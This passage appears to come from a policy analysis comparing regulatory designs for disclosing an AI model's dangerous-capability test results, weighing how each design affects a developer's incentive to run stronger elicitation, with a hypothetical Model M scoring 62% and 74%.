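| Likely effect on the decision to do the second run | Discourages it | Small | Encourages it, because the law requires stronger elicitation |

The first design could easily produce the least information, even though it looks the toughest. A developer that suspects the second run will go badly can stop at 62% and still comply fully. The design would work better on a developer that would do the second run anyway because it needs the result to decide on release.

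The second design is the cheapest and the closest to existing SEC rules. If the 74% score delayed Model M's release and the delay was material, investors would learn about the delay and perhaps the reason for it. But if the developer added a filter and released the model on time, the public might never hear about the score.

The third option would make the most information public, but it would also require the most from lawmakers. The SEC can create the furnished report and some of the exemptions, but the duty to test would have to come from Congress or the states. Someone would also have to define the minimum level of elicitation and keep raising it as methods improve, since a minimum that was right for Model M in March could be too weak by September.

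A safe harbor would not stop the share price from falling when the 74% result comes out. A developer that fears this may still test only as hard as the law requires. Letting an outside evaluator choose some of the tests would make it harder to do only the minimum, as inspectors do for mines.
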